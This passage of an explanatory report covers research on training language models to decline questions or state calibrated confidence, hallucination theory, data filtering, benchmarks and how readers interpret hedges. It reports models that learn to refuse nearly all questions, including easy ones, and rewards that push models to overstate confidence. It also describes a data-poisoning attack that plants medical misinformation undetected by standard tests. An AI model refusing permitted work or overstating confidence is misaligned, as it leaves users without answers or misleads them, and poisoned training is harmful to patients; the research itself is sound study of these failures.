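Once the model rarely answers, training produces few examples in which answering earns a positive reward. If *a* is the probability of answering, the strength of the training signal is proportional to *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand attempts. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. This should push the model back towards answering, but the same factor weakens the penalty's effect. Meanwhile, the average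 reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the training curve looks like steady progress.

Losing points on hard questions during training can make a model stop answering easy ones too. Che and colleagues found this with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which they tested on 500 held-out questions of a kind the model was good at. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less, though it still got 94% to 97% right when forced to answer. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions in a control run, the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps and recovered only after more than 6,000.

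The researchers built the mixture of questions so that answering everything would lose points, which is one of the conditions for collapse. Strong models often meet this condition when the questions are hard enough. Che and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which at least 33 of just over 36 public frontier models scored below zero at a penalty of 1. TruthRL may have avoided collapse because its training questions were easier for the model or came with retrieved documents. Its penalty of 1 is also low.

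The proposed solution is to have the model answer every question and report its confidence during training, as in RLCR, and to apply the threshold only afterwards. With this approach, the smaller model answered about 80% of questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The confidence figure came from a probe on the model's activations, so the experiment doesn't fully show that stated confidence would work as well.

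### Training one model for several thresholds

Ideally, one model would answer cautiously for an engraver and boldly for a quiz team. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, tried this by putting a randomly chosen threshold in each training prompt and setting the penalty to match. The model did not adjust its answers to the threshold. Its developers thought that training across many thresholds made the problem too noisy. Reinforced Hesitation argues that a single model lacks the capacity to handle every penalty.

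He and colleagues found a simpler cause in GRPO, a widely used training algorithm. GRPO samples several answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model answers eight times and is right in four. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, the rewards are +1 and −1. If the penalty is 9, they are +1 and −9, with an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 5. Both cases give +1 and −1 after the division, so the model can't learn to respond to the size of the penalty. Only groups that include a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal preserve some of the difference, and such groups were rare.

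He and colleagues removed the division. Large penalties then dominated training and made it unstable, so the researchers also scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, gradually increasing the scaling during training. With their method, RLEC, the 4-billion-parameter model declined about 19% of questions at a threshold of 10% and about 49% at a threshold of 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model clearly responded to the threshold, but its accuracy fell short of the requested 90%.

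Training has to introduce the scaling gradually. With full scaling from the start, a right answer receives a reward of 1 − *t* and a wrong one −*t*, where *t* is the threshold. The difference between these rewards is 1 at every threshold, and the model again failed to distinguish between thresholds. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, used exactly these rewards with Qwen3-14B. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions the model answered by only about two percentage points, and the reduction was no larger when the training penalty varied with the threshold than when it was fixed. The analysis by He and colleagues probably explains this.

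Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, changed the objective instead. Their method, GracefulRL, sets a level of caution *c* between 0 and 1 and maximises

(1 − *c*) × ln(share right) + *c* × ln(1 − share wrong)

The first logarithm falls without limit as the share of right answers approaches zero, so a model that declines everything gets a very bad score and a strong incentive to start answering again. The formula also makes the model cautious gradually. The best policy is to always attempt a question when its chance of success *s* is at least *c*, and otherwise to attempt it in a share (1 − *c*)/(1 − *s*) of cases, which shrinks as *s* falls. At *c* = 0.8, the model would still attempt a question with a 10% chance of success about 22% of the time.

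GracefulRL trains one model at five levels of caution, each described in words in the prompt. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the most cautious setting cut the error rate of a 4-billion-parameter model from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the share of right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. With a standard algorithm and a comparable reward, a smaller model learned to decline every training question. Across several sets of mathematics problems, GracefulRL gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than RLCR with a threshold.

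GracefulRL also works on tasks that don't have a single answer for the model to state its confidence in. In Minesweeper, for example, a model can stop taking risks before it hits a mine. Arora and colleagues found that a moderate reward for playing safe raised the share of games won from 67.4% to 77.4% and cut the share that ended on a mine from 17.0% to 6.0%.

### Is it better to select answers afterwards?

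A model trained to decline questions may make fewer errors because its answers have improved, not just because it declines questions it would get wrong. Zhang and colleagues separated these two effects by comparing methods that answered the same share of questions. On average, TruthRL was no better at identifying wrong answers than semantic entropy applied to the original model. About 84% to 85% of the questions each method declined were ones the original model had got wrong. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from giving better answers.

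They then trained models only to answer correctly, and afterwards used a probe to decide which answers to show. The table gives average error rates among the answers shown, for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. *UCPO* adjusts the reward for uncertainty during training. In each row, all three systems answered the same share of questions.

| Method trained to decline | Its error rate (%) | Original model with a probe (%) | Accuracy-trained model with a probe (%) |
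|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 24.8 | 20.9 |
| TruthRL | 26.9 | 31.5 | 26.0 |
| UCPO | 32.0 | 26.1 | 22.6 |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a probe on a model with no extra training. The probe's gain over TruthRL was small and came mainly from the one reasoning model in the test. Selecting answers afterwards has a more practical advantage, though, because the deploying organisation can change the threshold at any time. When Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with three different rewards for declining, the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings.

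Accuracy training often weakened a model's own confidence signals, such as its token probabilities, particularly in the Llama model. The probe weakened less because the researchers refitted it after training.

Terven and colleagues compared prompting, retraining and selection on 2,000 trivia questions. Their selector was a small add-on to the same model, trained on 8,000 questions and answers to predict whether an answer was right. The figures are averages for thresholds of 65% and 85%.

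| Method | Questions answered (%) | Errors among answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4 | 42.9 |
| Best of four reinforcement-learning variants | 27.6 | 22.1 |
| Recalibrated P(True) | 20.2 | 23.0 |
| Trained selector | 30.9 | 14.5 |

Stating the threshold in the prompt took few resources but left far too many errors. The selector had a lower error rate than any of the four retrained variants and answered slightly more questions than the best one. Training a selector took about 40 minutes, while each reinforcement-learning run took about two hours. Results for the reinforcement-learning variants differed so much between repeated runs that no comparison between them was conclusive.

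For factual questions, a developer should probably train the model for accuracy and use a selector to decide when to decline. The case for training the model itself to decline is stronger in mathematics and in tasks with several steps, where the model can detect that its reasoning has stalled. Zhang and colleagues didn't test RLEC or GracefulRL, so we don't yet know how these two would compare with a good selector on factual questions.

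### Flagging doubt during the reasoning

A confidence score at the end comes too late to influence the answer, so researchers have also trained models to write a marker meaning "uncertain" partway through their reasoning when it looks unreliable. In 2026 experiments on factual reasoning tasks, both the marker and a confidence score at the end sharply reduced overconfident errors and improved the answers. Either signal can also trigger a search. For example, if the marker appears while the model is trying to recall a birthday, the software can look up the date before the model gives one.

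The final score and the marker seem to work differently inside the model. Training for the final score sharpened a structure related to confidence that was already present after pretraining. Training for the marker taught the model to spot risky steps, mainly by changing its late layers. However, the marker is a yes-or-no signal, so an engraver can't use it to determine whether the remaining doubt is 5% or 40%.

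Training a model to give high confidence to right answers and low confidence to wrong ones also doesn't guarantee accurate percentages. Suppose the reward is +*q* for a right answer and −*q* for a wrong one, where *q* is the model's stated confidence. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is *q*(2*p* − 1), so a model that is 60% sure of a date does best by claiming 100%, and one that is 40% sure does best by claiming 0%. This reward is not a proper scoring rule, because stating the true probability doesn't earn the highest expected reward. A developer who wants usable percentages needs a reward like RLCR's, under which it does.

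### What training leaves unsolved

A model can learn to judge its confidence on one kind of question and fail to do so on another. He et al. trained models on mathematics problems and on questions with source passages, then tested them on SimpleQA Verified, where the model has to recall facts. The 30-billion-parameter model got only about 9% right. On a score that combines right answers and penalties, it got −0.309 with ordinary training, −0.311 with RLCR and −0.132 with RLEC, while declining every question would have scored 0. RLCR therefore did not help this model on the kind of question where invented facts are most likely, although it helped the smaller model.

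Selectors have the same problem. Terven and colleagues' selector scored below zero on a second set of factual questions when they kept the calibration from the first. Some evidence for GracefulRL, which Arora and colleagues trained only on mathematics, is encouraging. On AbstentionBench, a set of unanswerable and underspecified questions from fields such as history and medicine, its score for declining appropriately rose from 0.472 at a low level of caution to 0.677 at the highest. An ordinary chat model of the same size scored 0.590. Recognising that a question has no answer may transfer more easily than recognising that a particular fact is missing.

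All of these rewards also need a person or program to mark the answers. A model trained with a proper scoring rule learns to state the probability that its answer will be marked right. If the marking software rejects a fifth of right answers because of their wording, a model that is right 90% of the time learns to state 72%. Terven and colleagues checked 150 replies by hand and found 40 right answers that the software had marked wrong. They chose the replies to cover different kinds of case, so 40 in 150 is not the overall error rate, but it shows how easily such mistakes can enter training.

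Many requests, such as those for a travel plan or a summary, have no answer key or agreed way to grade the response, and an answer can be partly right. Tan and colleagues also point to questions that lack necessary information. A developer has to decide whether the model should reply "not enough information" with 100% confidence or guess with confidence near 0, and the scoring rule doesn't determine which is better.

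Training can make a model right 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence, but readers may still not treat those answers as 70% likely to be right. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) tried to account for the reader by having a second model act as a listener that accepts or rejects each answer. Training then favoured wording that led the listener to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. However, a simulated listener may take "probably" to mean 80% when a person would take it to mean 60%.

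## Filtering the training data and building larger models

A developer can also make answers more reliable by removing false text from the training data, or by building a larger model that retains more facts. Both change how often the model is wrong, but neither shows readers which answers are wrong. If a model gets 30 of 100 birthdays wrong and its successor gets only 10 wrong, the successor's 10 false dates still look like its 90 true ones. A few changes to the data are exceptions, because they affect whether the model admits doubt or can name a source.

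### Why error-free data still produces errors

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model can learn from entirely true text and still make facts up. Their proof compares writing a true statement with recognising one. Suppose we mix equal numbers of true birthday statements and random false ones, and count a statement as "true" if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They prove that the model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate when it sorts these statements. If a person never appears in the training data, the model can't distinguish their birthday from the other 364 dates. It sorts half of the statements wrongly, so it is almost certain to be wrong when it writes a date.

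Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a model will be asked about such a person using a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. If the data contains 1,000 birthday statements, and 200 of them concern people who are mentioned only once, then a statement picked at random has a 20% chance of concerning someone who appears nowhere in the other 999. So the next statement from the same source should concern a new person about 20% of the time. The model has a 1-in-365 chance of guessing that person's birthday, so it should get about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

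The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. If the other 800 statements cover 100 famous people with eight mentions each, two-thirds of the people in the data appear only once. The model's errors also don't have to be about the 200 people with a single mention, because it may well memorise a date that appears only once. The number of single mentions indicates how many people are missing from the training data.

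The full result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*w* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of training examples that are single mentions, *w* is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday) and *N* is the number of training examples. The term with *N* allows for chance. With a billion examples and *s* at 20%, the minimum error rate is just under 19%, before subtracting *δ*. With a million examples, it is below 8%. With 1,000, the formula gives no useful minimum, although 20% is still a reasonable estimate.

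The last term, *δ*, measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between how often statements the model considers likely appear in its own output and how often they appear in the training text. Pretraining normally keeps *δ* small, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions by rescaling its probabilities. A model that always replies "I don't know" never makes an error, but it has a large *δ* because it no longer writes like its training text. Kalai and colleagues also describe an error-free system that combines a database of answers with a calculator and declines to answer anything else. Their theorem therefore makes hallucination inevitable only for well-calibrated models that have had no training beyond pretraining.

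The proof assumes that each fact is random and unrelated to the others, that it can be written in only one way, and that users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them. Birthdays fit the first assumption well. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when a fact has several wordings or the data contains falsehoods. But if users ask mostly about famous people, the error rate could be well below 20%.

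Abstentions in the training text lower the estimate, because only answers count as single mentions. If 100 of the 200 single mentions said "I don't know" instead of giving a date, the expected error rate would fall to about 10%. But those abstentions would reflect what the writers knew. Someone writing an obituary knows the date of birth and has no reason to express doubt about it, even if a model trained on similar obituaries will have to guess.

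Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on small models by controlling the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Hallucinations increased with that share. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples cut hallucinations by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. Repetition works by making the model overconfident in the repeated statements, which increases *δ*. The method therefore reduces false statements but makes the model's probabilities less trustworthy, so it is a poor choice for an application that shows percentages.

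### What removing false text can achieve

Training data contains falsehoods, and models copy them. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors but did as well as clean models on the usual medical benchmarks. This was a deliberate attack on chosen topics, so ordinary mistakes scattered across the web may do less damage. But it shows that even when a filter misses very little false text, the model can still learn errors that standard tests don't reveal.

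Filtering is most valuable for the "honest mistakes" that confidence estimates miss. If the model learned a wrong birthday from fifty web pages that copied one another, filtering out those pages removes the cause. Filtering can't supply a birthday that appears on no page, but repeated sampling has a good chance of revealing that the model is guessing, so a developer has reason to use both.

A filter can also remove true facts. Suppose a scientist's birthday appears on a university page and a badly written blog. A filter that discards low-quality sites leaves only the university's mention of the date, and a stricter filter may remove both. Removing only false sentences would avoid this, but someone has to know which sentences are false. For an obscure birthday, the person checking the data may have no better source than the page itself.

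### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning a model on true examples can also make it less accurate if it doesn't already know the facts in them. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by how reliably a PaLM 2 model could answer them before fine-tuning, then varied the share of unknown facts in the fine-tuning examples. The model learned unknown facts more slowly than familiar ones, and the more of them it learned, the more often it gave wrong answers to other questions. Stopping fine-tuning early avoided most of the harm because the model had not yet learned many of the unknown facts.

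One explanation is that the model learns a habit from the examples as well as a fact. If training rewards a model for writing "10 September" when it has no information about someone's birthday, it learns to produce a date whenever a user asks for one.

Fine-tuning can reduce accuracy even when the facts aren't completely new to the model. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) reports that fine-tuning on true but little-known facts made two 7-billion-parameter models 5% to 10% less accurate on factual questions than fine-tuning on well-known facts. Using only the better-known examples worked as well as using the whole set, or better.

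Newer experiments show how learning new facts can make a model less accurate. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented biographies. The models began to hallucinate about unfamiliar people at the same time as they learned facts about familiar ones, and later fine-tuning on new people quickly damaged what they had already learned. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) studied how a newly learned fact spreads into unrelated answers. For example, a model trained on an odd text about the colour vermilion might start describing things as vermilion when they are not. The researchers could predict the size of this effect from the probability the model assigned to the keyword before it was trained on the text. Two changes to the training reduced the effect by 50% to 95%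 while the model still learned the new fact.

These results suggest choosing fine-tuning examples according to what the model already knows. Gekhman and colleagues got the best overall results by fine-tuning on facts that the model already answered correctly some of the time. A model trained only on facts it always got right did worse on facts it knew less reliably.

Developers can also keep the unfamiliar questions and change the answers. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that a model faced with an unfamiliar question imitates the answers it saw for unfamiliar questions during fine-tuning. It invents a date if those answers were specific dates, but tends to say "I don't know" if that was the answer it saw. R-Tuning's labels rely on the same principle. Unlike deleting the examples, this approach lets the reader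 see the model's doubt.

A library with 5,000 local birthdays in its catalogue should therefore be wary of fine-tuning a chatbot on them. Letting the chatbot search the catalogue is safer, because it doesn't have to recall the dates from memory and the reader can see the record.

### Hedges and source labels in the training text

A filter that favours confident, polished prose may remove sentences that contain phrases such as "I think". *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) found that models were 7% less accurate when expressions of high certainty were added to prompts than when expressions of low certainty were added. It also found that, in a popular pretraining dataset, expressions of doubt tended to appear in answers on question-and-answer websites, while expressions of certainty tended to appear in the questions. Deleting hedged sentences could therefore delete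 many real answers.

The study varied prompts, not training data, so it doesn't show how a model trained without hedges would behave. Keeping hedges in the training data teaches a model how people express doubt, but a historian's "probably born in 1820" reflects gaps in the archives rather than in the model's memory.

Labeling documents by source preserves information that filtering discards. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web address before its text for most of the training and left it out at the end. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way used 33% less data to match the results of ordinary training. Its answers to common-knowledge questions also improved when the prompt began with an invented address that sounded like a quiz site. The model had evidently learned something from the addresses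 about which kinds of site give factual answers.

Labels can affect how much a model learns from a text. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) attached random strings to training texts and used one string to mark texts that were useful for answering later questions. In further training, the model made more use of new texts that carried the "useful" string. A developer might therefore label doubtful pages instead of deleting them, but the experiment used artificial data and doesn't show that this would work across the web.

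Readers don't see any of these labels unless the model reports them. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to train a model to do this. The model first learns to associate each document's identifier with the facts in it, then learns to cite the identifier when asked. This worked on synthetic documents without making the model much worse at predicting text. In the birthday example, the model could give the reader a page to check, even without a web search. It could still cite the wrong page, so the application would have to confirm that the page exists and contains the date.

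### A warm-up on random noise

In *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, Cheon and Paik (2024) of KAIST, a South Korean university, tried to reduce a neural network's overconfidence before it sees any real data. A new network starts with random connection strengths. In their experiments, such networks favoured some answers with high confidence before they had learned anything.

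During the warm-up, the network trains on images of pure noise with random labels, and the software generates new images and labels at every step. There is no pattern to find, so the network does best by giving each of the ten possible labels a probability near 10%. It then trains on real photographs as usual, starting from low confidence.

The preprint's experiments used small image classifiers, feedforward networks with two to six layers, trained on sets of 500 to 32,000 photographs. The warm-up reduced calibration error for every combination of network depth and data size, and the reduction was largest for deep networks trained on few photographs. The warm-up also made the networks less confident about photographs of house numbers, which were unlike anything in their training data, so it was easier to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

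*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in April 2026. KAIST's announcement, *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure” … Reducing Overconfidence and Improving Reliability*, presents it as useful for generative AI and nearly all deep learning models. Cheon and Paik also say they are confident that it would carry over, but the preprint's experiments did not include a language model.

There is reason to doubt that the warm-up would help chatbots much. The image classifiers became overconfident because they had too little data for their size, whereas GPT-4's miscalibration on multiple-choice questions arose mainly during post-training. The effect of a warm-up would have to survive that later stage.

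### Knowing more and admitting ignorance

To compare models properly, a test has to measure what they know separately from how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, measures both with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from tax to Python libraries. Models answer without web search. They are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, so the results may understate how often some models guess in ordinary conversation.

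A second model marks each answer as correct (*c*), partly correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) or not attempted (*a*). The three scores are

accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate measures how often the model gave a wrong answer when it could have declined, counting only the questions it failed to get right. It is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. The index adds one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, which is a penalty *L* of 1.

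In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, 57%, but an index of only 20. Of the 43 questions in every 100 that it didn't get right, it therefore got about 37 wrong, which is a hallucination rate of 86%. It declined the other 6 or got them partly right. Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36% and an index of 26, which works out at about 46 right answers and 20 wrong ones per 100 questions.

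| Model | Leaderboard | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate (%) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 46 | 20 | 34 | 36 | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67 | 24 | 9 | about 73 | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Version 1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | about 69 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Version 1.1 | 59 | 5 | 36 | 11 | 54 |

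The numbers of right and wrong answers are per 100 questions. Several are calculated from rounded scores, so they could be off by about a point.

GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly than Opus 4.7, but it rarely declined to answer. Among the answers marked right or wrong, about 39% of GPT-5.5's were wrong, compared with about 30% of Opus 4.7's. GPT-5.5 scores higher overall unless the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about two-thirds of the credit for a right one.

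By September, GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard with an index of 44, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%, but gave wrong answers to nearly three-quarters of the questions it didn't get right. Astra was not among the three most accurate entries, so it got no more than about 65% right, and it must also have given fewer wrong answers than Fable 5.1 to reach an index of 44.

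MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate in September, at 1%, followed by G9v3-3B at 12% and G9v3-39A5B at 13%. MiniCPM5-1B may still be a poor source of facts, because a model can get a low rate by declining most questions. If a model answered 5 questions in 100 correctly, got 1 wrong and declined the other 94, it would have a rate of about 1% and an index of only 4. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0% and an index of 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the original test.

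Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the older ones. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with an index of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46. Carbon gets about 9 fewer questions right than Fable 5.1, but it gets only about 5 wrong, compared with Fable 5.1's 22. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its index is not among the top three, so it can have answered at most about half of the questions correctly.

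Low hallucination rates are therefore no longer limited to small models that know little. The best recent models can decline most of the questions they would get wrong, although Fable 5.1 shows that a highly accurate model doesn't always do so.

### What a larger model changes

Larger models can store more facts. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that a model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters could then hold 14 billion bits, which they estimated is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. That capacity applied when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. It fell to about one bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times. A larger model may remember more facts that appear only once in its training data, such as a person's birthday, but it can't recall facts missing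 from that data.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that no finite model can store every arbitrary fact. This is true, but it doesn't establish how close a real model can come to doing so. They also claim to prove that, for some possible set of right answers, every model must hallucinate on infinitely many inputs. Their printed proof uses the remainder when *k* is divided by *k* + 1, which is always *k*, so it establishes only one such input per model. Neither argument gives a useful estimate of how often a larger model will get an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, wrong.

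AA-Omniscience offers better evidence. Among models whose size is public, Jackson and colleagues found that those with more parameters were clearly more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, for example, scored better on the index than similar and larger models. In the launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis reports that Llama 3.1 405B beat larger versions of Kimi K2 because it guessed less, with a hallucination rate of 51%.

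The contrast was even sharper between two commercial models, whose sizes are not public. GPT-5 had 39% accuracy in the original test and Claude 4.5 Haiku only 16%. But GPT-5 scored lower on the index, at about −10 compared with −6 for Haiku, because its hallucination rate was 81% and Haiku's was 26%.

Comparing hallucination rates across models of very different sizes requires care because the models fail on different questions. A small model fails on most of the test, including subjects it has barely encountered, where it may be easy for the model to detect that it lacks the answer. A large model's failures are more often near misses. It may have learned the scientist's university, field and decade of birth, and this related knowledge could make a wrong date seem likely. A higher hallucination rate in the large model would then partly reflect harder decisions about when to decline to answer.

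*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography. Newer models gave more right answers, but they also avoided fewer questions and gave plausible wrong answers to many that older models would have avoided. Even the strongest models failed on some easy questions.

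The gain in accuracy has held up since then, and knowledgeable models still risk guessing too much. Avoidance, however, has not always fallen in newer models. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer far more often than the earlier o4-mini, and Gemini 4 Carbon now combines high accuracy with few wrong answers. The newer GPT models that Zhou and colleagues tested were both larger and more heavily trained on human feedback, so size alone may not have caused the drop in avoidance. Later training seems to matter more, including whether it rewards guessing or honest confidence.

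### Do people check less when errors are rare?

If a model is usually right, its users may stop checking its answers. Suppose a model makes 20 errors in 100 answers and an editor catches 80% of them, so 4 get into print. A better model makes only 5 errors. If the editor is as careful as before, 1 gets into print, but if she catches only 10% of them, 4 or 5 do. The better model reduces the number of printed errors only if she catches more than 20% of the errors it makes.

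People tend to miss rare targets. In an experiment reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), participants looked for objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Total misses still fell, from about 3.5 per 100 images to 0.3, because there were far fewer targets to miss. On these figures, a more accurate model would leave fewer errors in print, though the editor would be more likely to miss each error the model made.

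In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job applications, some of them with advice from an AI system whose quality varied at random. Recruiters with the better system spent less time and effort, followed its recommendations more readily, and made less accurate assessments than those with the poorer system. So the drop in attention can outweigh the gain from better advice.

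Neither experiment varied the error rate of a chatbot's factual answers, so the size of the effect for such answers is uncertain. The recruiters' situation is closer to an editor's. They could accept the advice without looking further, just as an editor who has seen fifty correct birthdays in a row can skip checking the next one, whereas the participants in the visual search had to examine every image.

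## Putting confidence into words and numbers

An editor who has seen an AI give fifty correct birthdays in a row is more likely to check the next one if the answer begins with "I'm not sure, but". A hedge like this is easy to add, but it only helps if readers take it to mean roughly the level of confidence the system measured, and decades of research on human communication suggest that they often don't.

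### What readers take "likely" to mean

In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent recalled a report that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant about a 65% chance, but a State Department official had assumed it was far lower. When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

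The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, tried to solve this problem with a fixed vocabulary of seven terms, such as "likely" (a probability of at least 66%) and "very likely" (at least 90%). The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested the vocabulary in 24 countries and 17 languages by asking people what probability they thought sentences from IPCC reports conveyed. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, only a small minority gave a figure above 90% for a "very likely" sentence, and the vast majority put it at around 70%. In general, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they thought "unlikely" events were more probable than the IPCC meant.

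A second version of the sentences gave the numerical range next to each term. This brought people's estimates closer to the guidelines, and for the most extreme terms it doubled the share of estimates that matched them. However, that share was small to begin with and may still be a minority after doubling, so adding numbers doesn't guarantee that people will read the term correctly.

If a chatbot writes "very likely" to mean 90% and its readers take it to mean 70%, the wording adds an error of 20 points, twice the overconfidence of the uncorrected birthday system in the earlier example. This misreading could accidentally cancel out a model's overconfidence. If a developer then recalibrated the model without changing the words, readers would be too doubtful.

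In advice to the IPCC, Budescu (2016) recommended letting authors narrow a term's numerical range when the data justify it, as in "Likely (65%–75%)". He argued that using both words and numbers would suit readers with different preferences and make the reports easier to understand across languages.

Phrases that convey the same probability can lead to different decisions. Teigen and Brun (1999) told some people there was "some possibility" that a migraine treatment would help, and others that it was "quite uncertain" whether it would. Both groups took their phrase to mean a chance of roughly 30%, but most of the first group recommended the treatment, compared with about a third of the second.

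Developers may also worry that users will trust them less if they admit doubt. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on this question with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. People noticed when a report mentioned uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the report used words instead of a numerical range. The experiments covered topics such as immigration and global warming, and trust may fall more when a chatbot expresses uncertainty.

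### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges in a preregistered experiment with 404 people in the United States. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers adapted these answers from real Copilot responses, and four of the eight were wrong.

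One group saw no hedges. For the other two groups, a randomly chosen half of the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

| | No hedges | First person | Impersonal | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the system | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Answered correctly | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
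| Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | not asked |

The first-person group agreed with the system significantly less often than the group that saw no hedges, and gave significantly more correct answers. The impersonal group's results moved in the same direction, but not significantly. When compared directly, the two hedged groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy, only in willingness to use the system, although people often cite the study as showing that first-person hedges work better.

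In the impersonal group, agreement was 85% for unhedged answers and 71% for hedged ones. In the first-person group, the drop was smaller, from 80% to 73%, and not statistically significant. First-person hedges may have made people warier of all the system's answers, including unhedged ones. When the system was wrong and did not hedge, the first-person group answered correctly 44% of the time, compared with 33% in both the impersonal group and the group that never saw a hedge. This part of the analysis was exploratory and has wide margins of error.

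*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found much stronger effects in a simulated trivia task that tested many opening phrases. People relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" only 4% of the time, compared with 88% for "I'm sure it's." The tasks probably explain much of the difference between this study and Kim's. Kim's participants saw a full answer with links and had to choose yes or no, and even people without the system chose the same answer as it did 58% of the time.

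People also responded differently to near-synonyms, relying on "I'm fairly sure it's" 68% of the time and "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. With so few, the 16-point gap could be chance, though the gap between "sure" and "not sure" is far too large to be.

Later experiments support the idea that hedges encourage checking, but not that stronger hedges are always better. In one test of a chatbot that cited sources, hedged answers led people to check the citations more often. They accepted fewer answers whose citations didn't match, but the hedge had little effect on whether they accepted answers with matching citations. In another experiment, 156 people played the word game Codenames with simulated AI advice. Medium uncertainty produced better performance, trust and satisfaction than either high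 or low uncertainty.

### Matching the words to the model's confidence

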